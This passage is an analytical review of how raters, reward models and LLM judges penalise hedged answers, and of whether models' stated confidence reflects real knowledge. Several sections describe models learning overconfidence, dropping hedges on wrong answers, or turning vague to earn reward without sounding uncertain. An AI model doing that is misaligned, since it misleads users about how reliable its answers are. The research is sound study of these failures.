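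GPT-5 wrote a short description of each feature, such as "uses emojis", after seeing five pairs in which it was strong. A smaller model tested the description on 300 other pairs, and the researchers discarded descriptions that didn't match. Finally they estimated how each feature affects the probability that answer A beats answer B:

$$P(A\text{ wins})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta z+\gamma \ell)$$

Here z is how much more strongly A shows the feature than B does, ℓ is the difference in length, α is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a probability. A positive β means raters tend to choose answers with the feature. The researchers report the effect as a change in win rate at equal length. A change of −14 points means the answer with the feature wins about 43% of the time and the other answer wins 57%.

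| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on personal preferences and circumstances | +1 |
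| PKU-SafeRLHF | Uses hedging and tentative language instead of direct statements | +3 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |

HH-RLHF is the Anthropic dataset that Zhou and colleagues also searched. Its −14 is weaker evidence that raters dislike doubt than it looks, because the feature covers both expressing uncertainty ("I think it's Nouakchott") and deflecting the question ("Why do you want to know?"). A rater could dislike only the deflection. Movva and colleagues warn that raters who merely wanted an answer might teach a model to avoid all uncertainty. The HH-RLHF features also predict raters' choices poorly. They achieved only 30% of a reward model's improvement over chance, compared with 93% for the LMArena features.

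The PRISM results show that raters don't always reward certainty. The project encouraged participants to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. Participants disliked definitive opinions, but they also disliked answers that expressed uncertainty instead of engaging with the question. They disliked refusals to give an opinion on a controversial topic even more (−14). They seem to have wanted balanced, substantive answers. In Community Alignment, where one model wrote four answers reflecting different values, an answer that depended on the user's preferences did about as well as a definite recommendation.

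Preferences evidently depend on the subject and the audience. The Reddit data consists of human-written comments ranked by upvotes, so its +8 reflects the preferences of forum readers, not paid raters. LMArena's users compare chatbots for their own purposes, and they strongly dislike refusals (−31), often when the request was harmful. Some of their dislike of cautious framing may have the same cause.

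The table's feature for PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, comes closest to describing hedged wording alone. Its effect is positive but only three points, which is too small to show that raters like hedges. It also doesn't support the claim that raters generally dislike them.

Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, from all seven datasets. Their results therefore mostly concern advice and opinion, and show little about how raters treat "I think" in front of a fact. The effects are also correlations, so some other property of the answers may have caused the raters' choices.

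### How accuracy could produce the same numbers

Accuracy is an obvious candidate in the data that Zhou and colleagues counted. Suppose that raters pay no attention to hedges at all. When only one of two answers is correct, they pick it 70% of the time, and otherwise they choose at random. Suppose also that hedged answers are right 50% of the time and plain answers 70% of the time, independently of each other. When a hedged answer meets a plain one, there are three possibilities:

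| Which answer is right | Share of pairs | Hedged answer wins | Wins per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the hedged answer | 15% | 70% | 10.5 |
| Only the plain answer | 35% | 30% | 10.5 |
| Both or neither | 50% | 50% | 25 |

The hedged answer wins 46% of comparisons, so raters who don't care about hedges appear to dislike them. If h and p are the shares of hedged and plain answers that are right, and a is how often raters pick the correct answer when there is only one, then the hedged answer's win rate is

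$$W=\tfrac{1}{2}+\left(a-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)(h-p)$$

The rate is 50% only if hedged and plain answers are equally accurate, or if raters can't tell right from wrong.

A 20-point accuracy gap is realistic, since Zhou and colleagues found about that difference between hedged and boosted answers in the models they tested. The assumption that raters are right 70% of the time is less certain. If they notice only a fifth of errors, roughly the rate in Hosking's baseline answers, and guess otherwise, they pick the correct answer 60% of the time. The hedged answer then wins 48% of comparisons.

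In the preference data, texts with a hedge were chosen 47.1% of the time. Raters who ignore hedges could produce most or all of the difference from 50%, and so could accurate raters who mildly dislike hedges. The counts can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Hosking's results suggest another explanation. Crowdworkers noticed a larger share of the errors in uncertain answers than in assertive ones. If a hedge prompts raters to look more closely, even a rater who cares only about accuracy will prefer a wrong answer without a hedge to an equally wrong answer with one. A model trained on that choice will still learn to leave out the hedge.

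### When a rater is right to dislike a hedge

Researchers can separate the effect of hedging from that of accuracy by showing raters two versions of an answer that differ only in the hedge, such as "It's Nouakchott" and "I think it's Nouakchott". Both versions are right and nearly the same length. Raters who ignore hedges would choose each version half the time, so a consistent departure from 50% would show that the hedge affects their choices.

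Sah and colleagues varied advisers' confidence separately from their accuracy. Without feedback, participants still rated confident advisers as more credible, which accuracy can't explain. The experiment only comes close to testing how people rate a language model's answers, because the advisers gave percentages instead of phrases like "I think", and participants rated a person's credibility, not the quality of an answer.

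Controlled pairs, which present the same answer with and without a hedge, need to include wrong answers as well as right ones. If a model is asked for the capital of Mauritania and correctly answers Nouakchott, a rater who knows the capital should prefer the plain version, because the hedge makes the reader doubt something true. If the model wrongly answers Nouadhibou, the same rater should prefer "I think it's Nouadhibou", because the hedge at least encourages the reader to check. A rater who prefers the plain version in both cases is rewarding certainty regardless of the facts.

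An overall preference for plain answers isn't necessarily a bias. If 70% of the answers in a set of controlled pairs are right, a perfectly informed rater will choose the plain version 70% of the time.

Raters also have good reason to reject a hedge that replaces an answer, or one that a model attaches to everything. When Hosking and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B Chat the sloe gin question with no instruction about tone, it warned that making the drink at home might be illegal and that some recipes might contain toxic ingredients, but gave no recipe. A rater could reject that reply without disliking honest doubt.

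Even when raters choose with good information, the label on a pair records only which answer they preferred, not by how much. An unnecessary "I think" may lead a reader to spend a minute checking, while a wrong drug dose stated plainly could do serious harm. Each counts as one choice in the preference data, so seven plain answers that are slightly better outnumber three that are dangerous. A model trained on such data could still learn to hedge its wrong answers, but only if it could distinguish them from its right ones.

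## How reward models and automated judges pass on a bias against doubt

Most reward models turn raters' choices into scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer gets a single score, r. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma(r_A-r_B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

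If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%.

For one pair of answers, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual loss as −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. Suppose that raters see many pairs that differ only in a hedge, and that the plain version wins a share w of them. If Δ is the plain version's lead, the average loss is

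$$L(\Delta)=-w\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-w)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

This is lowest when σ(Δ) = w, or

$$\Delta=\log\frac{w}{1-w}$$

If plain answers win 55% of comparisons, an ideal reward model scores them higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. This lead reflects the raters' preference without exaggerating it.

The exaggeration comes when the language model trains on that score. Under the formula for preference training, a reward gap of Δ multiplies the odds of a hedged answer by exp(−Δ/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Combining this with the formula for Δ gives

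$$\text{odds of hedging after}=\text{odds before}\times\left(\frac{1-w}{w}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When β is 1, the odds of hedging change by the same factor as the raters' choices. When β is 0.1, they change by that factor to the tenth power. If w is 55%, the odds then fall about 7.4-fold, and a model that hedged 20% of the time hedges about 3% of the time.

| Plain answers win | Reward gap | Hedging rate after training, β = 1 | Hedging rate after training, β = 0.1 |
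|---|---|---|---|
| 52.9% | 0.12 | 18.2% | 7.3% |
| 54% | 0.16 | 17.6% | 4.8% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 17.0% | 3.3% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 14.3% | 0.4% |

The first row uses the preference data Zhou and colleagues counted, in which hedged texts won 47.1% of comparisons. The second uses the invented raters who ignored hedges but noticed some errors, so that plain answers won 54% of the time. A reward model that can't check facts may treat "I think" as a sign of error and lower the score of every answer that contains it, right or wrong. The language model can then earn a higher reward by deleting the hedge and keeping the error, so even raters who don't dislike doubt could produce a model that hardly ever hedges.

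The calculation assumes that a hedge lowers the reward by the same amount on every answer and changes nothing else, that the reward model learns the raters' rate exactly, and that training reaches its ideal result. It also assumes that all raters share one set of scores.

The value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, preferred answers scored an average of 2.8 points higher than rejected ones with one reward model and 10.7 points higher with another. A β of 0.1 would allow much more drift with the second model.

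### Scores for hedged answers

Zhou and colleagues measured how an older reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, scores epistemic markers. OpenAssistant had trained the model on the four preference datasets in which Zhou and colleagues counted hedges and boosters. They gave it questions such as "What is the capital of X?" with replies that contained only an opening phrase, such as "I think it's". The test covered 183 question-reply pairs and 30 common phrases. The last column of the table shows how often people relied on each kind of opening in the first Marvin experiment.

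| Opening phrase | Average reward | People's reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | 86% |
| Boosted | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedged | −1.86 | 9.5% |

People relied on plain and boosted openings about equally, but the reward model scored plain ones more than three points higher. A language model trained on these scores would learn to drop boosters as well as hedges.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 5.9-point gap means raters would choose the plain version 99.7% of the time. The raters behind the training data showed a much weaker preference. But a reply that stops before naming a city is incomplete, and a reward model trained on complete texts may score such fragments erratically.

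Fein and colleagues tested the same OpenAssistant model and four newer reward models on complete answers. They compared answers that began "The answer is..." with the same answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". The questions came from four collections covering school mathematics, academic subjects, trivia and mixed reasoning.

They argue that a reward model that can answer the questions should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. None of the five did so reliably. The first two columns below show the average results across the four collections, with each counted equally.

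| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats the same answer stated plainly | Hedged right answer beats a plain wrong one | Accuracy lost when the right answer has a hedge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 34% | 40% | 9.4 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 |

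All five models usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. When the right answer contained a hedge and the wrong one didn't, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, and three of the models did worse than chance. One of those three, Skywork's Llama model, led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. On the mathematics questions, it scored the hedged right answer above the plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

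The OpenAssistant model lost the least accuracy, and it scored the plain version of a wrong answer higher only about two thirds of the time. That is hard to reconcile with an average gap of nearly six points, so the scores for bare phrases probably exaggerate its bias against hedges in real answers. The newer models are much better at judging answers in general, but their bias is stronger.

On academic questions, Skywork's Llama reward model penalized hedging almost as often when it failed to identify the right answer as when it succeeded. Fein and colleagues separated the questions on which the model ranked the right answer first from those on which it didn't. It scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time in the first group and 98.6% in the second.

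The Allen Institute's model behaved differently on trivia. It scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged one 85% of the time when it ranked the answers correctly and 24% when it didn't. It also scored hedged wrong answers above plain wrong ones 63% of the time, the only such case among the 20 combinations of model and collection. How a reward model scores hedges can therefore depend on whether it identifies the right answer, but for this model the effect was much weaker on the other three collections.

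These percentages count how often one version scored higher, not by how much, so they can't go into the amplification formula. A reward model that always preferred the plain version by a hundredth of a point would still score 100%. The researchers also did not train language models on these rewards to see whether hedging declined.

The test also used only one hedge, which adds seven words to a short answer. In a separate test, the OpenAssistant model gave longer solutions to mathematics problems higher scores, while the four newer models gave them lower scores. The newer models' larger penalties for hedging could therefore be partly penalties for length. But the mathematics test compared solutions of about 170 and 480 words, so it isn't clear that seven words would matter. A control that added seven words without expressing doubt, such as a restatement of the question, would help to settle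 this.

### Confidence scores attached to answers

Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models favour confidence stated as a number. They took nearly 3,000 pairs of chosen and rejected answers from the original RewardBench and added an instruction asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10. They then attached a random score to each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low.

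One of the two main models tested, ArmoRM, is an ordinary reward model. The other, Tulu 2 DPO, is a chat model trained by direct preference optimisation. Rearranging the formula for this training gives the model an implied reward equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability before, plus a constant for each prompt. Answers that training made more likely have higher implied rewards.

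| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected answer beats chosen one, no confidence scores | 8% | 25% |
| Rejected answer with high confidence beats chosen one with low confidence | 59% | 36% |
| Chosen answer scores higher with high confidence than with low | 97% | 60% |
| Rejected answer scores higher with high confidence than with low | 87% | 59% |

ArmoRM picked the worse answer 8% of the time without confidence scores and more than half the time with them. The last two rows compare an answer with itself, so only the confidence score can explain the result. ArmoRM favoured high confidence somewhat more often for good answers than for bad ones. Tulu 2 DPO's preference was much weaker and nearly the same for good and bad answers.

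Leng and colleagues note that reward models' training data generally contains no confidence scores, so this preference probably doesn't come from raters who compared them. ArmoRM may have learned to reward confident prose and extended that pattern to confidence scores. It may also treat "Confidence: 9" as something like a mark of nine out of ten, which would have little to do with how raters react to "I think".

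The same study compared two chat models with their versions from before preference training. Each model answered multiple-choice questions that require common sense, then rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The earlier versions used a wide range of scores, while the later ones mostly gave high scores. One of the later versions, Tulu 2 DPO, had shown a mild preference for high confidence in the first test. That preference could have had a large effect on what the model writes, but the experiment can't rule out other causes.

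Fein and colleagues ran a similar test with the labels "low", "medium" and "high". They checked whether a reward model favoured higher confidence on questions where it could pick out the right answer. The correlation ranged from almost zero for the OpenAssistant model to 0.35 for Skywork's Llama model, where 1 would be a perfect match. The Skywork model had penalised verbal hedges almost regardless of whether it could pick out the right answer, so a reward model can respond quite differently to a label and a phrase that mean roughly the same thing.

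### Language models as judges

An LLM judge that helps label preference data, as GPT-4.1 did for Olmo 3, could pass a bias against hedges to a new model even if no human rater shares that bias. Judges also grade finished models, which gives developers a reason to make their models hedge less if hedging lowers their scores.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five judges on pairs of answers to the same instruction, one right and one wrong. GPT-4o added common hedges and boosters to the answers, and people checked that the edited answers sounded natural and that the right one was still clear. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The table shows how often each judge picked the right answer.

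| Judge | Both plain | Right answer boosted, wrong one plain | Right answer hedged, wrong one plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 67.4% | 46.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 83.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 89.8% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 90.9% | 88.3% |

Every judge did worse when the right answer contained a booster than when it was plain, and worse still when it contained a hedge. The effect was smaller for the stronger judges, perhaps because they identified the right answer with more confidence and relied less on its wording. The OpenAssistant reward model also ranked plain phrases highest, then boosted ones, then hedged ones.

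In a second task, the judges marked single answers to factual questions as correct or incorrect by comparing them with a reference answer. A hedge should make no difference to that comparison, but GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain and 73.7% when they were hedged. Llama 3 8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more of these answers with a hedge (88.5%) than without one (86.5%).

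Some of the hedges were extreme. One answer began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then gave a name. A strict judge might reasonably treat that as declining to answer, but human judges didn't. Nine people, three for each version, marked 100 of the same answers with 87.3% accuracy for the plain and boosted versions and 87.0% for the hedged ones. People who have the correct answer in front of them can evidently ignore a hedge. They may still dislike it when choosing between answers, which this task didn't ask them to do.

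The bias can also reverse a comparison between two models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time when neither model hedged. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, it won only 22.8% of the time. A developer who relied on the second result would pick the weaker model because it sounded more certain.

The judges in that study date from 2023 and 2024, and no one appears to have repeated the test on current ones. Using a larger model may not remove the bias. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had seven models score hedged and confident answers to job-interview questions. All seven gave the confident answers higher average scores. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, had the largest gap, with averages of 3.74 for confident answers and 2.44 for hedged ones.

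The interview answers are less closely matched, though. In one example, the confident explanation of a programming concept mentions how it helps engineers, while the hedged one doesn't. And a candidate who says "I think one of my strengths is problem-solving" is probably being modest rather than expressing doubt.

Judges can also differ in how much weight they give a hedge, even when they agree that it is there. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models judge about 50,000 pairs of answers, first overall and then on 87 attributes, including hedging, assertiveness and calibration. In comparisons among 19 of the judges, when two disagreed about which answer was better, they still agreed 85.9% of the time about which answer had more of a given attribute. This figure covers only attributes on which both judges gave a clear verdict that didn't change when the answers swapped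 places.

The researchers then estimated how much weight each judge gives to each attribute. Each judge's weights were stable, but they differed considerably between judges. Two judges could therefore both label an answer as more hedged, while only one scores it lower for that. If so, a developer who changes the judge may change how much the next model hedges, even with the same prompts and candidate answers.

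### Vague answers and hedged answers

Reward models seem to favour vague answers more than people do, which is surprising if they penalise doubt. Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o to write a specific and a vague version of answers to 100 questions, mostly about research on language technology. Four reward models scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time on average and disagreed with the majority of human judges on more than half of the pairs. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as judges, also favoured vague answers much more than people did.

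Three of the study's authors were the human judges for this part because the questions required expert knowledge. They had designed the test believing that a preference for vague answers to scientific questions is a clear flaw, so other experts might have been more tolerant of them. Outside raters judged the four other features studied, such as length and jargon.

A vague answer need not contain any hedges. One of the study's examples is "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." All four claims are plain statements. The specific version says that exercise reduces visceral fat and lowers the risk of diabetes. A hedge weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim, while vagueness makes the claim itself less informative, so an answer can have either without the other:

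| | Plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | "The bridge closed on 3 May." | "I think the bridge closed on 3 May." |
| Vague | "The bridge has had some problems." | "I think the bridge has had some problems." |

GPT-4o's instructions were to write a broad overview with little detail, with no mention of doubt. A broad overview written without hedges can sound both knowledgeable and certain, so the results don't contradict the evidence that reward models penalise hedges.

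Vagueness gives a model another way to deal with uncertainty. The model that splits its answers between Nouakchott and Nouadhibou could say "I think it's Nouakchott", which is informative but loses reward for the hedge. It could also say "It's a city on the Atlantic coast", which is true of both cities and needs no hedge. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalise vague claims less because such claims are harder to disprove. If a reward model penalises hedges but not vagueness, training could make answers less specific without making them sound less certain. Researchers who measure only hedging and accuracy might see an improvement, because vague claims are more often true.

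The study also shows why it is hard to tell whether a reward model has exaggerated its raters' preferences. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, people chose the answer formatted as a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer was a list. The reward models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of the specially written pairs, but people who judged those pairs favoured structure about as often. The gap between the two figures therefore need not mean that the models exaggerated. Ordinary pairs differ in many ways at once, which can hide a strong preference for any one feature.

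Raters chose hedged texts slightly less than half the time in ordinary preference data, but they might reject them far more often if the texts differed only in hedging. To find out whether reward models exaggerate raters' bias, researchers would need to show people the same hedged and plain answers that Fein and colleagues gave to reward models, and ask which they prefer. No published study appears to have done this.

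## Whether stated confidence reflects knowledge or copied phrasing

When a chatbot says "I'm 90% sure", it may be reporting how likely its answer is to be right, or writing the kind of number that usually appears at that point in a conversation. A single reply can't show which, because the words would be the same. Researchers have tried to distinguish the two by tracing stated confidence to training documents, checking whether models use each expression of confidence consistently, and giving a model the same questions in different social roles.

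### Tracing a stated number to training documents

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, estimated which training documents influence a model when it states its confidence. They needed models with public training data, so they used chat models from the Allen Institute's OLMo and OLMo 2 families, along with Tülu 3. Each model answered 4,817 questions. After each answer, they used a second prompt to ask the model for the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the answer was correct.

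For every question, the researchers searched the training data twice and kept the ten best matches each time. One search was for documents that share words with the question and answer. For a question about who escaped from Alcatraz, these might include pages about the prison. The other search was for documents on any subject that share words with the confidence prompt and the number the model gave in reply.

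They then estimated each document's influence from gradients. A gradient shows how to adjust a model to make a text more probable. If the gradients for two texts point in similar directions, a small training step on one also makes the other more probable. The influence score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\psi(d)=\frac{g_d\cdot g_t}{\lVert g_d\rVert\,\lVert g_t\rVert}$$

Here g_d is the gradient for a training document, and g_t is the gradient for the test exchange (question, answer, prompt and stated number). The score is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

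Finally, the researchers compared the influence of each of the ten content-related documents with that of each of the ten confidence-related ones, making 100 comparisons per question. They divided the number of comparisons the content-related documents won by the number they lost, so a ratio above 1 means the content-related documents had more influence. The last column below converts the combined ratio into the share of comparisons that the content-related documents won, ignoring ties.

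| Model | Pretraining data | Later training data | Both | Comparisons won by content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 54% |

Confidence-related text influenced OLMo2-13B more than content-related text did in 56% of comparisons. Xia and colleagues suggest that this model may be mimicking the language of certainty, but the difference is modest. The finding that larger models are no better grounded in content is also based on very few models, with only one comparison between two sizes from the same generation.

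Later training had no consistent effect on the ratio. Preference training or reinforcement learning raised it for OLMo-7B and Tülu 3 but not for the two OLMo 2 models. Later training generally didn't move a model's ratio from one side of 1 to the other, which may mean that pretraining matters more.

The method has several weaknesses. A search for shared words misses relevant documents that use different ones. The models come from two generations, but all the pretraining searches used one existing index of a corpus called Dolma v1.7, so the searches may have missed documents that some models trained on. Influence scores for single documents are noisy, and different ways of summarizing them can give different results. For OLMo2-13B, the content-related documents had the higher average influence but lost most of the comparisons.

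A more serious problem is that the stated number hardly affects the ratio. When the researchers left the number out of the test exchange, the ratio went from 0.78 to 0.75 for OLMo2-13B and from 1.42 to 1.41 for OLMo2-7B. The ratio therefore can't explain much about why a model wrote 0.9 instead of 0.5, though the researchers take the small change as a sign that the method is robust.

Even a perfect trace would be hard to interpret, because stating confidence draws on two kinds of knowledge. A person who says "I'm 90% sure it's Nouakchott" has learned something about Mauritania and something about how people use percentages. A model needs both too, so the influence of documents about confidence doesn't show that its stated confidence is unrelated to what it has learned about the subject. The study also covers only confidence stated as numbers, and a model may learn to use "I think" differently.

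### One marker, several levels of confidence

A model could have its own consistent way of using markers. If it wrote "perhaps" only when its internal confidence was about 0.9, it would mislead readers at first, but they could learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan tested for this by measuring what they call marker internal confidence, the average internal confidence of the sentences in which a model uses a given marker. If a marker E appears in S sentences, s₁ to s_S, then

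$$\text{MIC}(E)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\text{conf}(s_i)$$

where conf is the share of resampled answers that don't contradict the sentence.

Suppose a model writes "I think" in three answers to a history quiz, and researchers sample ten more answers to each question. If one, three and five of these contradict the original, the model's confidences are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and their average, 0.7, is the marker internal confidence of "I think". If none, one and two contradict the original in a geography quiz, the marker internal confidence there is 0.9. Someone who learned how the model uses "I think" from the history quiz would underestimate its confidence in geography by 0.2.

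Liu and Cohan told 13 models to use at most one marker per sentence when uncertain, and tested them on 11 datasets. They counted the absence of a marker as a marker too. They estimated each marker's confidence on one set of questions, then measured the average error on new questions from the same task and from other tasks. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Error, same task | Error, other tasks | Spread between markers | Agreement in ranking |
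|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The markers' meanings were fairly steady within a task and less so across tasks. Different markers also had similar meanings. Their spread is the standard deviation of their confidence levels divided by the mean, so if GPT-5's markers averaged 0.8 on a task, a spread of 0.16 would put most of them between about 0.67 and 0.93.

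The researchers checked that internal confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 within each task, so constant certainty doesn't explain why the markers were close together. However, the range could be this wide even if very few answers were uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the smallest errors, but a model that is nearly always confident would have small errors however it used its markers.

The last column shows whether markers kept the same order from one task to another. It uses Spearman's rank correlation, which for n markers without ties is

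$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between a marker's ranks on the two tasks. The high values are less impressive than they look, because plain statements tend to rank near the top. Suppose that plain statements come first on both tasks and three hedges appear in exactly opposite orders. The hedges alone have a correlation of −1, but adding plain statements raises it to 0.2.

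When Liu and Cohan excluded plain statements, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B. It barely changed for the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B. So for most of the models reported, whether an answer contains a hedge is more informative than which hedge it contains.

An earlier paper, *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025), found similar instability. It defined a marker's confidence as the percentage of answers containing it that were correct. On one dataset, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" 31 times and was right 20 times, so the phrase had a confidence of about 65%. Across seven models, the average calibration error was 8 percentage points on new questions from the same dataset and 18 on other datasets. When the models stated their confidence as a number instead, the error was 17 points.

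The accuracy of answers containing a confidence marker, such as "fairly certain", also rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy on a dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76. The models seem to keep using the same phrases when the questions get harder, as they would if they were copying phrasing. If "fairly certain" had a fixed meaning, a model would use it less often on hard questions, and the answers containing it would be right about as often as on easy ones.

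Telling a model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty can reduce the spread between its markers. When Liu and Cohan did this in a system prompt, the spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though earlier work had found that this kind of prompt improves faithful calibration as readers would judge it.

### What a faithfulness score can hide

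Faithful calibration defines a marker's meaning by how readers interpret it, rather than by how the model uses it. Averaging the faithfulness of all answers would favour a model that is usually confident and never hedges. The usual score, cMFG, therefore groups answers by internal confidence, averages the faithfulness in each group, and weights the groups equally.

This score can still look good when a model's tone has nothing to do with its confidence. If every answer sounds equally certain, at a level d, and the groups cover the whole range from 0 to 1, the score is approximately

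$$1-\frac{d^2+(1-d)^2}{2}$$

A model that always sounds completely certain scores 0.5, and one that always sounds half certain scores 0.75.

The score can also be too low. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a perfectly faithful model whose confidence never falls below 0.6. The groups for lower confidence are empty, so the calculation gives them a default score of 0.5, which lowers the average. The paper's corrected version, cMFG*, covers only the range of confidence that a model shows.

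*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* applied the corrected score to models that write out long chains of reasoning. It estimated internal confidence in three ways, and QwQ-32B averaged 0.73 using hidden states, 0.76 using token probabilities and 0.67 using repeated sampling. A model with a constant, moderate tone could score about as well, so these results don't show that QwQ-32B's wording follows its internal confidence.

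The three estimates of a model's confidence also differ. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, QwQ-32B's average confidence was 82%, 61% or 70%, depending on the method. Its reasoning steps sounded 55% certain on average, and 11% of its answers were right. It sounded less confident than it was by all three estimates, but still much too confident for its accuracy. In matched pairs of models, training on reasoning alone did not make the wording more faithful to the model's confidence.

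### The same questions in different roles

In the role-playing experiment by Ulmer and colleagues, models answered the same questions in different roles, and how well a model's markers matched the correctness of its answers varied drastically from role to role. The role descriptions included motives as well as social rank. For example, an employee wanted to impress the boss, and a suspect under interrogation wanted to avoid suspicion.

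For verbal markers, the researchers used Yule's Y, a measure of association between two yes-or-no properties. It uses four counts:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted | a = 40 | b = 10 |
| Hedged | c = 10 | d = 40 |

In its standard form,

$$Y=\frac{\sqrt{ad}-\sqrt{bc}}{\sqrt{ad}+\sqrt{bc}}$$

For these invented counts, Y is (40 − 10) ÷ (40 + 10) = 0.6. Y would be zero if boosted and hedged answers were right equally often, and negative if hedged answers were right more often.

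In the study's tests across roles and academic subjects, the use of confidence markers ranged from perfect to the reverse of what a reader would expect, and the calibration error of stated percentages was as high as 44%.

People also hedge more with superiors, so a model that imitates people should change how often it hedges when it plays a citizen talking to a monarch. That alone needn't change Y. If a role made a model drop half its hedges on right answers and half on wrong ones, c and d would both halve and Y would stay the same. A large change in Y suggests that the role also affects which answers the model hedges.

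Some of the extreme values may arise because Y equals 1 whenever b or c is zero, provided that a and d are not. A model that boosted only five answers, all of them right, would get a perfect score even if it hedged 150 right answers and 50 wrong ones. This could easily happen with 250 questions and models that sometimes used few markers. The models may also have given different answers in different roles, which would change Y even if they chose their markers in the same way.

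### Evidence that models can assess their own answers

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that a model's stated confidence depends on an assessment of its answer, which would not be true if the model only copied the language of confidence. They studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, as it rated its confidence in its answers to trivia questions. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break after an answer can't depend on a later request for a rating.

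The researchers took the activations at that line break from a question the model was unsure about and inserted them into one it was confident about. The model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The opposite swap raised its stated confidence. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had no such effect, so the activations seem to carry an assessment of the answer.

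The researchers also blocked the model from using particular parts of the text when it produced its rating. With a short prompt, blocking the line break changed the rating about 21% of the time. Blocking the question and answer changed it only about 10% of the time, no more than blocking an unrelated position. The model therefore seems to retrieve an earlier assessment instead of working one out when asked. Most of these results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B and for a reasoning model, Magistral Small.

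The assessment is more than a copy of the token probabilities. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while several measures based on token probabilities together explained 10%. But the assessment can be wrong. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, meaning that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one 71% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 0.5, and average token probability scored 0.75.

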